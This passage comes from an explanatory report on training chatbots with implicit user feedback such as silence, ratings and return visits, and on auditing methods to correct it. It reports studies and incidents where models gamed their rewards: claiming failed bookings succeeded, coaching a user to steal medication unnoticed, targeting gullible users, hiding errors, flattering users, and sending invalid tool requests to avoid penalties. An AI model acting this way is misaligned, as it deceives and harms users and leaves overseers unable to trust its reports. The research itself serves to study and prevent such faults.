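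The chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been through safety training and behaved well in most of the tests beforehand. The researchers designed four settings in which bad behaviour could earn good ratings.

| Setting | What tended to raise the ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Supporting a harmful wish, such as gambling or taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
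| Booking travel, hotels, restaurants or events | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on trying something risky, such as smoking | Persuading the user to try it, since the simulated user then enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

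The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot described this as a temporary loan and advised her on how to avoid being noticed. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

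In real therapy conversations, many people would value an honest answer, so the researchers also mixed users who rewarded harmful advice with users who did not. The first group's profiles described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when this group made up 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

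In follow-up tests, the chatbot learned which users to target without being told who was gullible. Half of the users in these tests rewarded harmful advice. When the profiles differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, the chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than with the original profiles. When the two groups had identical profiles and opening messages, it could distinguish them only by their replies. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with the users who rewarded harmful advice and 20% of conversations with the others.

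### Safeguards that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. In the therapy setting, this reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the chatbot's results on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests could have concluded that the safeguard had worked.

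The tests were poor at detecting the problem. They often showed no change after training on ratings that can be gamed, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot's scores matched those of the original model. A test is unlikely to find behaviour that appears only with certain users unless it includes people like them.

The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions of this filter, including one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case. In the therapy and political settings, the conversations that passed the filter were mostly borderline, yet the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from them.

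In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead. For example, it might ask a traveller, "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" The filter often missed this, although the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the error and that hiding it was deceptive. The simulated error message may have encouraged this behaviour, because it included an instruction not to suggest a booking after an error.

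### From simulated ratings to silence

These results show what training can produce, but they don't measure how often it happens in real products. The simulated users could be easier or harder to influence than real people, the booking tool always failed, and the researchers acknowledge that risky choices do not usually lead to higher ratings. The feedback also represented explicit thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings rather than silence or continued use.

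The booking setting comes closest to a reward for silence. A traveller who believes a flight is booked has no reason to complain, so a chatbot that lied about booking it would earn the reward. The traveller may find out at the airport, but by then the developer could have trained on the conversation. The therapy setting is a weaker analogy because a rating from 1 to 10 distinguishes an answer that delights the user from one the user merely accepts, while silence gives both the same label. Rewarding silence would therefore put less pressure on the chatbot to become more extreme, although it would still penalise a sensible refusal that made the user angry.

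Targeting could carry over to training on silence because some users notice more faults than others. Suppose 20% of answers in style A are wrong and 30% in style B. Experts complain about 50% of style A's mistakes and 45% of style B's, while novices complain about 10% and 5%. Experts then complain about 10% of all answers in style A and 13.5% in style B, and novices about 2% and 1.5%. A model that can recognise an expert from the wording of a question would earn the most reward by using style A with experts and style B with novices. Novices would therefore get more wrong answers because they are less able to recognise them.

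### More convincing but no more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used human evaluators to study whether this kind of training makes errors harder to detect. They compared small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it. Each reading model was trained against one of two reward models. One reward model had been trained on earlier evaluators' judgements of such arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. Wen and colleagues rewarded the programming model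 for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because their evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests.

Training made people approve more answers but barely improved correctness. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
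|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluators' judgements | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

If a rejection counts as a complaint, the complaint probability for wrong programs fell from about 0.70 to 0.52 after training. These evaluators were paid to look for mistakes, so ordinary users would probably complain much less often, both before and after training. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540, so they hadn't become lazier.

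The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and contradicted itself less often when defending a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read. In one example, its program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

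However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports major bugs in the code. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to game, and may account for much of the result. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. A commenter in the online discussion *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* says that Wen defends the setup as realistic.

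Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and Carroll had helped lead the work on simulated users. But their criticism means the percentages in the table are not reliable estimates of what ordinary RLHF does. The programming reward looks weak even without the bugs, because the problems had 34 tests on average and the model needed to pass only two. A reward for silence could be about as weak, though, since a user who runs a function once and moves on has applied only one simple test.

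### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Theory also supports the incentive to mislead, independently of that experiment. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved a theorem about evaluators who see only part of what a system does, form a belief about what probably happened in the rest, and judge the result accordingly. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so with unlimited feedback it finds the behaviour that looks best to them.

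Lang and colleagues compare how good a course of events looks to the evaluator with how good it was. The difference is an overestimate when it looks better and an underestimate when it looks worse. Averaged over everything a system does,

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

Suppose the behaviour that looks best is not the behaviour that is best. Compared with the best behaviour, it has a higher apparent value but a lower true value, so the gap between its apparent and true value must be larger. By the formula, either its average overestimate must be larger, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or its average underestimate must be smaller, which they call overjustification, or both. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

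One of their examples involves an agent that installs software and can hide error messages from the log the user reads. The following values are illustrative. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, and the user values a success at 10, no attempt at 0, a visible failure at −4 and a hidden failure at −6, because it is harder to diagnose. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the user thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried.

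| What the agent does | True average value | Average value judged from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, with errors visible | 3 | 3 |
| Tries, with errors hidden | 2 | 4.7 |
| Does not try | 0 | −0.6 |

Training on the user's judgements would teach the agent to hide errors, which is called deceptive inflation. Hiding errors would look better to the user unless they put the chance of a hidden failure above two-thirds.

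Overjustification means doing a task less well in order to keep others from underestimating one's work. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. A chatbot could similarly end every answer with a long account of its checks, which prevents complaints from users who doubt its answers but wastes all users' time.

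The formula holds for any reward that differs from true value, including silence. Because the theorem is so general, it cannot be used to predict how large the harm will be, and the overestimate might be trivial. It also assumes that the evaluator does not know how the system behaves. A user who knew that an agent always hid its errors would distrust an empty log, and Lang and colleagues note that the discrepancy disappears for an ideal reasoner who knows exactly what the system tends to do.

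Telling the training algorithm what the evaluator believes can help, and in a small test it led to the best behaviour in three of four cases where standard RLHF failed. The researchers attribute one of the three to luck, because the feedback did not contain enough information to identify the right goal. If people react the same way to two different outcomes, no amount of that feedback can show which one they prefer.

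### Agreement as a way to win approval

Later research has focused on sycophancy, which can raise approval without improving an answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains mathematically how this happens. If people prefer answers that agree with what they already believe, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and training the chatbot to maximize those scores makes it agree with more false claims. The paper also derives a policy that stays as close as possible to the usual result of RLHF without becoming more sycophantic than the original model.

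*Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that training on short-term approval blurs the difference between comforting people and endorsing their beliefs. A user who is afraid that strangers are following them may need comfort, but they are unlikely to complain whether the chatbot comforts them or confirms the fear.

Sycophancy may also have causes other than feedback. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found sycophancy in models before any training on human feedback, although a later attempt did not reproduce the finding on OpenAI's models. A developer therefore needs to compare a sycophantic chatbot with its version from before feedback training to tell whether the feedback caused the sycophancy.

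### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, flatter users, fuel anger and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

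The ratings are explicit feedback, so the case is only an analogy for training on silence. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and newer data. It describes the ratings as a likely contributor, not a proven cause. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

The checks before release didn't prevent the problem. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' reactions. It completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's instructions two days later to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

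Continued use may also have influenced the decision to release the update. *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a Decoder article based on New York Times reporting, describes a candidate called "HH" that won the live tests because users returned to it more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic. In its account, OpenAI confirms that it looks at usage patterns in such tests but does not mention return rates.

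If the report is accurate, OpenAI rewarded continued use without putting it into the training algorithm. Choosing the version that people return to most is a form of best-of-N selection among whole models. A developer who removes a signal from training but still uses it to decide what to release therefore still favors models that score well on it.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help if the company asks people later whether the advice was good, but a flattering model could also do well if the company instead counts how often people return.

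### Cursor's training on live users

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has described two systems that learn from what programmers do with their suggestions. The first, Tab, predicts the next edit while a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for one that the user doesn't accept, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

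0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets more reward by making no suggestion whenever p is below 25%. Cursor penalizes the model when a user ignores a suggestion and keeps typing, so it treats the user's silence as disapproval. It can do this because accepting a suggestion takes one keystroke and programmers do it constantly.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before. The improvement came almost entirely from removing suggestions that people would not have accepted. Removing them makes the editor less distracting, but the higher acceptance rate doesn't show that the accepted code was better.

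The second system, Composer, carries out longer tasks such as editing several files. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can collect reactions, retrain the model, test it and release a new version in about five hours. In live tests, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%.

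Fewer dissatisfied messages means more silence, which could result from fewer faults or from less noticeable ones. The lasting edits are some evidence of improvement, since programmers often delete code that doesn't work, but code with an unnoticed bug also stays. The faster responses may also have reduced complaints.

Cursor also disclosed two loopholes. One involved the tools Composer uses to read files and run commands. Cursor initially discarded any example with an invalid tool request, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by sending invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor closed this loophole by counting invalid requests as failures.

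In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward penalised bad code but not missing code. Some of these questions were useful, but the reward never favoured going back to editing. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward. It reports that the rate would otherwise have collapsed.

Both loopholes arise for the same reason that Tab sometimes shows nothing. When training penalizes failed attempts but not inaction, a model gets the most reward by avoiding tasks it will probably fail. Cursor wanted this behavior from Tab but not from Composer. A chatbot trained on silence would have a similar incentive to give vague answers, because users can rarely point to an error in them.

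### How one version shapes the next version's data

When a developer retrains repeatedly, each model affects the data used to train the next. Users who notice mistakes may leave, which removes their complaints from the next dataset. Those who stay may check the chatbot's answers less as they grow used to its style, or more after relying on a wrong answer.

The experts and novices described earlier show how this can reverse the reward. Suppose the chatbot must use one style with everyone, and each dataset contains enough answers in both styles to compare them. The first dataset comes from 200 experts and 800 novices. Before each new dataset is collected, 60% of the remaining experts and 10% of the remaining novices leave.

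| Dataset | Experts | Novices | Complaints about style A | Complaints about style B | Style selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 800 | 3.6% | 3.9% | A |
| 2 | 80 | 720 | 2.8% | 2.7% | B |
| 3 | 32 | 648 | 2.4% | 2.1% | B |

At first, experts complain enough about the less accurate style, B, that the reward doesn't select it, which protects everyone. Once experts supply less than 12.5% of the answers, the same reward selects style B. The complaint rate for the selected style falls from 3.6% to 2.1% while its error rate rises from 20% to 30%, so the chatbot would appear to the developer to be steadily improving while it was getting worse.

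Some evidence suggests that people who object to a chatbot's behaviour use it differently afterwards. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who felt manipulated by a chatbot's sycophancy and stopped having conversations with it, using it only for practical tasks. Their later logs would contain few complaints about flattery. The study doesn't establish how common this is.

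The loop can also correct itself. Jones and colleagues found that people became much warier of a misleading assistant when they learned the right answers. If programmers discover bugs within a day, more of them may start checking the code, and the next dataset would then contain more complaints. Whether this correction happens depends on whether users learn about the mistakes and stay long enough to react.

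Williams and colleagues tested only part of this loop. In each round, they trained their chatbot on its own latest conversations, and its behaviour became more extreme, but the simulated users never left or grew suspicious.

### Small weights, other rewards and frequent retraining

A developer could reply that nobody trains a chatbot on silence alone, that giving silence a small weight alongside rewards for accuracy and safety should prevent most of these problems, and that frequent retraining should correct the rest.

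The reply is partly right. In the two-style example, suppose the developer adds a reward for correctness with weight w. Style A then scores 0.96 + 0.8w and style B scores 0.97 + 0.7w, so the result reverses and style A scores higher when w is above 0.1, a tenth of the weight given to silence.

But this assumes that the developer can measure correctness. Suppose an automated checker finds 60% of style A's errors and only 35% of style B's, because errors that are hard for users to spot are often hard for the checker to spot too. The checker would flag 12% of style A's answers and 10.5% of style B's. Style B would score higher on both rewards, so it would come out ahead however they were weighted. Other rewards protect against hidden errors only when they detect errors that users miss.

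Live tests at Meta by Han and colleagues support the case for small weights, because the needless goodbyes were mainly a problem in the version with the highest weight on hearts. The researchers found the goodbyes by reading the answers, so the comparison shows only that a smaller weight reduced a fault they could see.

The GPT-4o update is harder to reconcile with the reply. The ratings were only one of several rewards, yet OpenAI believes adding them helped weaken the reward that had restrained sycophancy.

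Small weights can also add up when a developer retrains often. In the usual form of RLHF, a penalty of strength λ keeps the new model close to a reference model, and the best policy under that penalty satisfies

new odds of style B = old odds × exp(reward difference / λ)

With a reward difference of 0.01 and λ = 0.1, one round of training raises the odds of style B by about 10%. A model that used both styles equally would then use style B 52.5% of the time, a change that is easy to overlook. If each round uses the previous version as its reference, the share reaches 73% after ten rounds and more than 99% after 50. A developer who retrained every five hours would complete 50 rounds in under 11 days. Keeping the original model as the reference would prevent this build-up, but it would also limit how much the model could learn from later data.

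Jackson and colleagues make a better argument for frequent retraining, which is that the data then come from a model very close to the one being trained. Old data increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. They also argue that live users expose cheating that a simulated test would miss, so each attempt to cheat becomes a kind of bug report. Cursor caught Composer's missing edits because it was tracking the edit rate. OpenAI likewise reversed its update within days because the flattery was obvious to users.

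Frequent retraining helps much less with a fault that users don't notice. If Composer learned to write code that looked right but failed months later, more edits would stay in the code and fewer users would complain. Cursor would receive no bug report, and five hours later it could release a version that wrote such code slightly more often.

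## Checking and correcting these signals before training

A fault that users don't notice stays in the data unless somebody looks for it. A team that wants to train on silence should begin by having experts check a random sample of the answers that drew no complaint. The result shows how reliably silence indicates a good answer in that product, and several of the later corrections depend on it.

### Auditing silent turns

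Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and users complain about 40 of them. The team picks 200 of the other 960 at random, and experts find that 33 of these, or 16.5%, are bad. If the same share applies to all 960, about 158 of the answers without complaints were bad. Adding the 40 that drew complaints gives 198 bad answers, so the complaint probability for a bad answer is 40/198, or about 0.2.

With 200 checks, the true share of bad silent answers could plausibly be from about 11% to 22%, so the complaint probability could be from 0.27 down to 0.16. Cutting the margin of error from 5 percentage points to 2 would take about 1,300 checks and a larger log. The team should also check the 40 complaints. If 10 of them were mistaken, users reported 30 of 188 bad answers, and the complaint probability is 0.16.

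An audit can correct a misleading comparison based on complaints. In the earlier example of two answer styles, users complained less about style B, even though it was less accurate. If experts checked 200 answers in each style that drew no complaints, they would expect to find about 33 bad ones in style A and 56 in style B.

The audit fails when experts miss the same faults as users. If the experts catch only 80% of bad answers, the 33 they found imply a total of about 41, and the complaint probability falls to 0.17. The team can estimate the experts' catch rate by planting known errors in the sample and counting how many they find.

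Expert checks are also slow. Potts and Sudhof found that a thorough review of one conversation could require extensive research and was often feasible only with AI assistance. They used models much stronger than the ones that wrote the answers, and they acknowledge that a developer monitoring its newest model would lack this advantage. Agreement between two models is a poor substitute for expert review. Potts and Sudhof's annotators agreed less when they saw the conversation alongside the shared report (a kappa of 0.77) than when they saw only the report (0.84).

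### Treating silence as a missing label

The team learns from the audit roughly how many silent answers were bad, but not which of the 760 unchecked ones were. Elkan and Noto (2008) addressed a similar problem in biology in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*. They wanted to find proteins that belonged in a specialised database, which listed known members but had no list of proteins that didn't belong. Researchers call this positive-unlabelled learning, where a "positive" is a member of the group they want to find. For a chatbot, that group is the bad answers, so a complaint is a positive label and silence is a missing label.

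The method assumes that nobody complains about good answers and that users are equally likely to complain about every bad one. If c is the complaint probability, then

P(complaint | answer) = c × P(bad | answer)

P(bad | answer) = P(complaint | answer) / c

The team trains a classifier to predict complaints and divides its predictions by c. If an answer has a 6% chance of drawing a complaint and c is 0.2, it has a 30% chance of being bad. Once the user has stayed silent, that chance falls slightly. With g as the predicted chance of a complaint,

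P(bad | answer, silence) = (1 − c)/c × g/(1 − g)

which gives 4 × 0.06/0.94, or 25.5%. The team then adds the silent answer to the training data twice, as a bad answer with a weight of 0.255 and as a good one with a weight of 0.745. An answer that drew a complaint counts as bad with full weight.

Elkan and Noto point out that dividing every prediction by the same number doesn't change their order. Best-of-N selection would therefore choose the same candidate with or without the correction. The correction is useful when the team needs actual error rates, for example to set a cut-off or combine this score with other rewards.

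Elkan and Noto also estimate c without an audit, by averaging the classifier's predictions over labelled examples. In a simulation where the true value was 0.2, they got 0.193 from only 20 labelled examples. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) criticises this estimate for assuming that every example resembling the labelled ones is positive. Suppose every complaint concerns tax questions, half of the tax answers are bad, and users complain about 20% of those bad answers. The predicted complaint rate for tax answers is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%, so the method would estimate c as 0.1, as if every tax answer were bad.

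The complaint rate alone can't show how many answers are bad. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) explains that missing labels can mean either that positive examples are rare or that people seldom label them. If 4% of answers draw complaints, that could mean 5% are bad and users report 80% of those, or 40% are bad and users report 10% of those. An audit can distinguish between the two.

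### When the complaint probability varies

Bekker and colleagues give the example of medical records, which list a disease only if the patient saw a doctor. Whether patients go depends on how severe their symptoms are and on their social and economic circumstances. Complaints about a chatbot vary similarly. Suppose half of the 1,000 answers concern code, which users can run, and half concern health.

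| | Code | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 500 | 500 |
| Bad answers | 80 (16%) | 120 (24%) |
| Complaints | 32 | 8 |
| Complaint probability | 0.4 | 0.067 |
| Estimated share bad, using 0.2 for both | 32% | 8% |
| Estimated share bad, using separate probabilities | 16% | 24% |

If the team used a single complaint probability for both subjects, it would conclude that the code answers were four times as likely to be bad as the health answers, although the health answers were worse. It can avoid this error by auditing the two subjects separately. But if it splits its 200 checks evenly, the complaint probability for health could plausibly be from 0.05 to 0.10, so the estimated number of bad health answers could vary by a factor of two.

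Bekker and colleagues use a propensity score, e, which is the chance that a positive example with given features receives a label. For each complaint, they count 1/e bad answers and add one good answer with a negative weight of 1 − 1/e. The negative weight offsets the silent bad answers that were counted as good. For health, 1/e is 15, so the 8 complaints count as 120 bad answers, which is the correct total. The 492 silent answers count as good, and the negative weights subtract 8 × 14 = 112, leaving 380, which is also correct.

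Large weights also magnify errors. One mistaken complaint about health would count as 15 bad answers, and if the team set e at half its true value, it would estimate 240 bad answers instead of 120. If no user notices a kind of fault, e is zero and there are no complaints to weight. The method then counts every answer with that fault as good, as the original rule did.

The team also has to choose which features affect e. If e could differ for every answer, nobody could tell a good answer from a bad one that users never report, so Bekker and colleagues let e depend on only some of the features. Auditing every combination of ten subjects, three levels of expertise and two languages separately would require 60 groups. Instead, the team can fit one model to predict bad answers and a simpler one to predict complaints, improving each in turn. However, users probably complain more about glaring faults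 than subtle ones within the same subject, and this method doesn't account for that.

### A test on language models

In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested these corrections on reward models, using copying as a sign of approval instead of using complaints. They assume that a user copies an answer only if they like it and would normally copy that kind of answer. An uncopied answer may be bad, or it may be a good reply in a casual chat, where people rarely copy anything. Their method, ImplicitRM, estimates the chance that the user liked the answer and the chance that they would copy it if they did. These two estimates determine how much each uncopied answer counts as good or bad.

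The researchers simulated copying on three public datasets whose ratings they knew. The table shows R², where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every uncopied answer as bad | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best earlier method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

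Earlier methods achieved most of the improvement. The correction helped most when feedback was rare. If users copied only 10% of the answers they liked, ImplicitRM's R² on UltraFeedback was about 0.65 higher than the simplest method's, but at 90% the advantage was about 0.10. Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to train a chatbot, Qwen2.5-7B. It scored 0.93 on HarmBench, a safety test, when trained with ImplicitRM and 0.84 with the simplest method.

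These results show that the correction can work when the data follow the assumed pattern, but the experiment didn't include copying by real users. The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased also assumes that its estimates of who liked what are correct. Someone may copy a wrong answer because they believe it, so even a perfect correction would recover what users liked, which isn't always accurate.

### Learning from complaints alone

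A team can avoid estimating anything about answers that drew no response by training only on complaints, but some ways of doing this still favour silence. In reinforcement learning, giving −1 for a complaint and 0 for silence favours the same behaviour as giving 0 for a complaint and 1 for silence, because the two schemes differ by a constant, so the chatbot could still get more reward by hiding its mistakes.

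Learning from the content of a complaint is safer. If a user writes that the paint estimate covers only one coat, the model can learn to allow for the second. In the method by Li and colleagues described earlier, the main adapter learns from such corrections by minimising the sum of two differences:

difference from the model's behaviour when it sees the correction + λ × difference from its behaviour without any feedback

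The second difference discourages unrelated changes, so that fixing a date doesn't also alter the chatbot's style.

However, this approach does not fix faults that nobody reports. Suppose users can notice 100 of 200 bad answers and complain about 40. If training fixes half of the noticeable ones, complaints fall by half, to 20, but bad answers fall by only a quarter, to 150. The share of bad answers that draw complaints also drops from 0.2 to 0.13, so a team that kept using 0.2 would estimate 100 bad answers instead of 150. The team therefore needs a new audit after each substantial change to the model.

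### Asking silent users

The team could also choose silent users at random and ask them about a particular answer. Unlike an expert audit, this finds only the faults that users noticed. In the earlier breakdown of 960 silent users, 100 had missed a fault and 60 had noticed one. If 200 of the 960 answered honestly, about 12 would report a problem, while experts reviewing the same 200 answers would find about 33 bad ones. The difference shows how many faults users miss, so the team learns more by doing both.

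Choosing people at random helps only if enough of them reply. Suppose 80 of the 200 reply and 8 of them are unhappy. That is 10% of the replies, but the share of all 200 could be as low as 4% or as high as 64%, depending on the 120 who didn't reply. The team also has to reach people who have left the app, since they may be the most dissatisfied. It should keep some of the replies out of training. Otherwise the chatbot may learn to produce good survey results, and the team will have no independent check.

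Asking the question can also change the answer. A user who is asked whether the paint estimate was right may check it for the first time and find the mistake. Their answer helps the team find errors, but it doesn't measure what the user thought before being asked.

### Asking after the result is known

Some mistakes become obvious only when the user acts on the advice, so the best time to ask for feedback is afterwards. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on later judgements produces a better chatbot. They built a shopping assistant that could see the features of three products, while the customer could learn about them only by asking. For example, a customer might want a television with 8K resolution when none of the three had it.

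A language model played the customer and judged pairs of conversations. It made its judgements immediately after the conversation for one version of the chatbot, and after learning whether the purchase met the customer's needs for the other. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on each set of judgements and then had 200 people try the two chatbots, half using each version. Participants gave ratings from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase was suitable. True value is −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price.

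| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on later judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two versions almost equally before they knew the outcome. For the version trained on immediate judgements, these early ratings had no significant correlation with true value. This version sometimes falsely claimed that a product had the feature the customer wanted. The version trained on later judgements was also more accurate on a general test of factual errors, averaging 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the version trained on immediate judgements.

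Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes because waiting for real ones would be slow and could expose people to harm. The simulator must not treat the chatbot's claims as evidence, or the chatbot could improve its score by exaggerating. Excluding those claims removes the reward for deception, but it doesn't correct an honest mistake. If the simulation also omitted the second coat, it would show that 4.5 litres was enough.

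The experiment favours the method because the researchers gave participants a clear need and revealed the outcome immediately. In a real product, the team might wait weeks for a reply, and someone who followed medical advice and recovered may not know whether the advice helped. If the developer retrains every few hours, the reply will also be about a version it replaced long ago. Asking users later is therefore better for checking a training method than for supplying rewards for each update.

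### Using signals to find problems

A signal too weak to use as a reward can still help reviewers decide what to read. In the data from Saito and colleagues, a reviewer who read 100 messages at random would find about 18 that followed a disappointing answer. If a detector were right for a third of the messages it flagged, a reviewer who read 100 flagged messages would find about 33. The reviewer would spend some time reading false alarms, but these would not become training labels.

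In one false alarm, a user pasted a line of code after the chatbot had explained how to build a search function. The GPT-based detector classified the change of subject as dissatisfaction when it was also given the chatbot's answer. A reviewer can recognise this kind of mistake, but a pipeline that used the detector's output as a reward would penalise the answer.

The team still needs random audits, because flagged conversations don't show how common errors are overall and the detector will miss some kinds of error. It also must not choose between model versions by the number of flags, because that would turn the detector into a reward even if its output never entered the training data. Return visits were reportedly used this way before the GPT-4o update.

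### Leaving out attachment and distress

Conversations in which users are attached to the chatbot or in distress need separate treatment, since continuing or approving may be poor evidence of whether the user benefits. A developer could remove these conversations before training a reward model. In the earlier example of a social chatbot, attached users received 36% of the answers. Suppose a classifier finds 60% of those answers and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. After the developer removes the flagged answers, attached users would still account for 20% of those remaining.

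Limiting how much data each user contributes would work better in this example. If the team kept only the first five answers each user received, attached users would supply about 15% of the data, without the team having to judge anyone's emotional state. But the limit would also remove useful feedback from long projects, so it suits a social chatbot better than a coding assistant.

Neither method teaches the chatbot how to respond to someone in distress. If the developer removes those conversations without replacing them, the chatbot will learn least about some of the situations where mistakes do the most harm. Clinicians could write or assess replies for training, so the developer would not have to treat a user's continued messages as approval.

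### What developers promise and what outsiders can check

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for", and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign of success. By this standard, a user who gets an answer and leaves counts as a success, which avoids the main error of rewarding continued use in a task assistant.

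OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. It says that people whom ChatGPT helps will want to subscribe for the long term, so it also has a commercial reason to value return visits. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, returning is better evidence of benefit than staying. However, people said they were more likely to return to a sycophantic chatbot, so the policy rules out one poor measure but keeps another that flattery can raise.

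The same statement introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. The example reminder has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither fits someone who wants to leave but found the conversation useless. OpenAI doesn't say that it uses these clicks as feedback, but a developer who used them that way would record approval from people who only wanted to stop.

OpenAI also reports working with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries to write scoring guides for complex conversations. It says it is developing tools to detect emotional distress, which are meant to help ChatGPT respond and direct people to support. It doesn't say whether it excludes flagged conversations from training.

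Outsiders can see whether the reminders appear, and they can test how ChatGPT responds to a goodbye, as De Freitas and colleagues did with companion apps. They can't tell from its answers how much weight a reward gives to return visits, or whether managers released a version because more users returned. An outside auditor would need the list of training signals, the results of tests comparing versions, and the reasons for choosing each release. The auditor could also check a random sample of answers followed by silence instead of relying on the developer's own error rate.

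### Consent to training

Users of WildChat received free access to ChatGPT in exchange for the public release of their conversations, with identifying details removed. Like consent to training, this agreement gave permission to use the conversations but did not show that users approved of the answers.

Letting users opt out of training can also change the data. Suppose 200 experts complain about 50% of bad answers, 800 novices complain about 10%, and everyone receives the same number of bad answers. Overall, the probability that a bad answer draws a complaint is 0.18. If half of the experts opt out, it falls to about 0.14 among the remaining users. The team should respect their choice and audit the remaining logs separately, instead of applying the complaint rate for the whole product.

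Some of the remedies need more personal data than training on a single conversation does. To detect dependence or ask a user about an outcome weeks later, the developer has to keep a link between the conversation and the person. Users who agreed to let the developer use their chats to improve its answers may not have expected this, so the developer should ask for separate consent.

### Rules for companion chatbots

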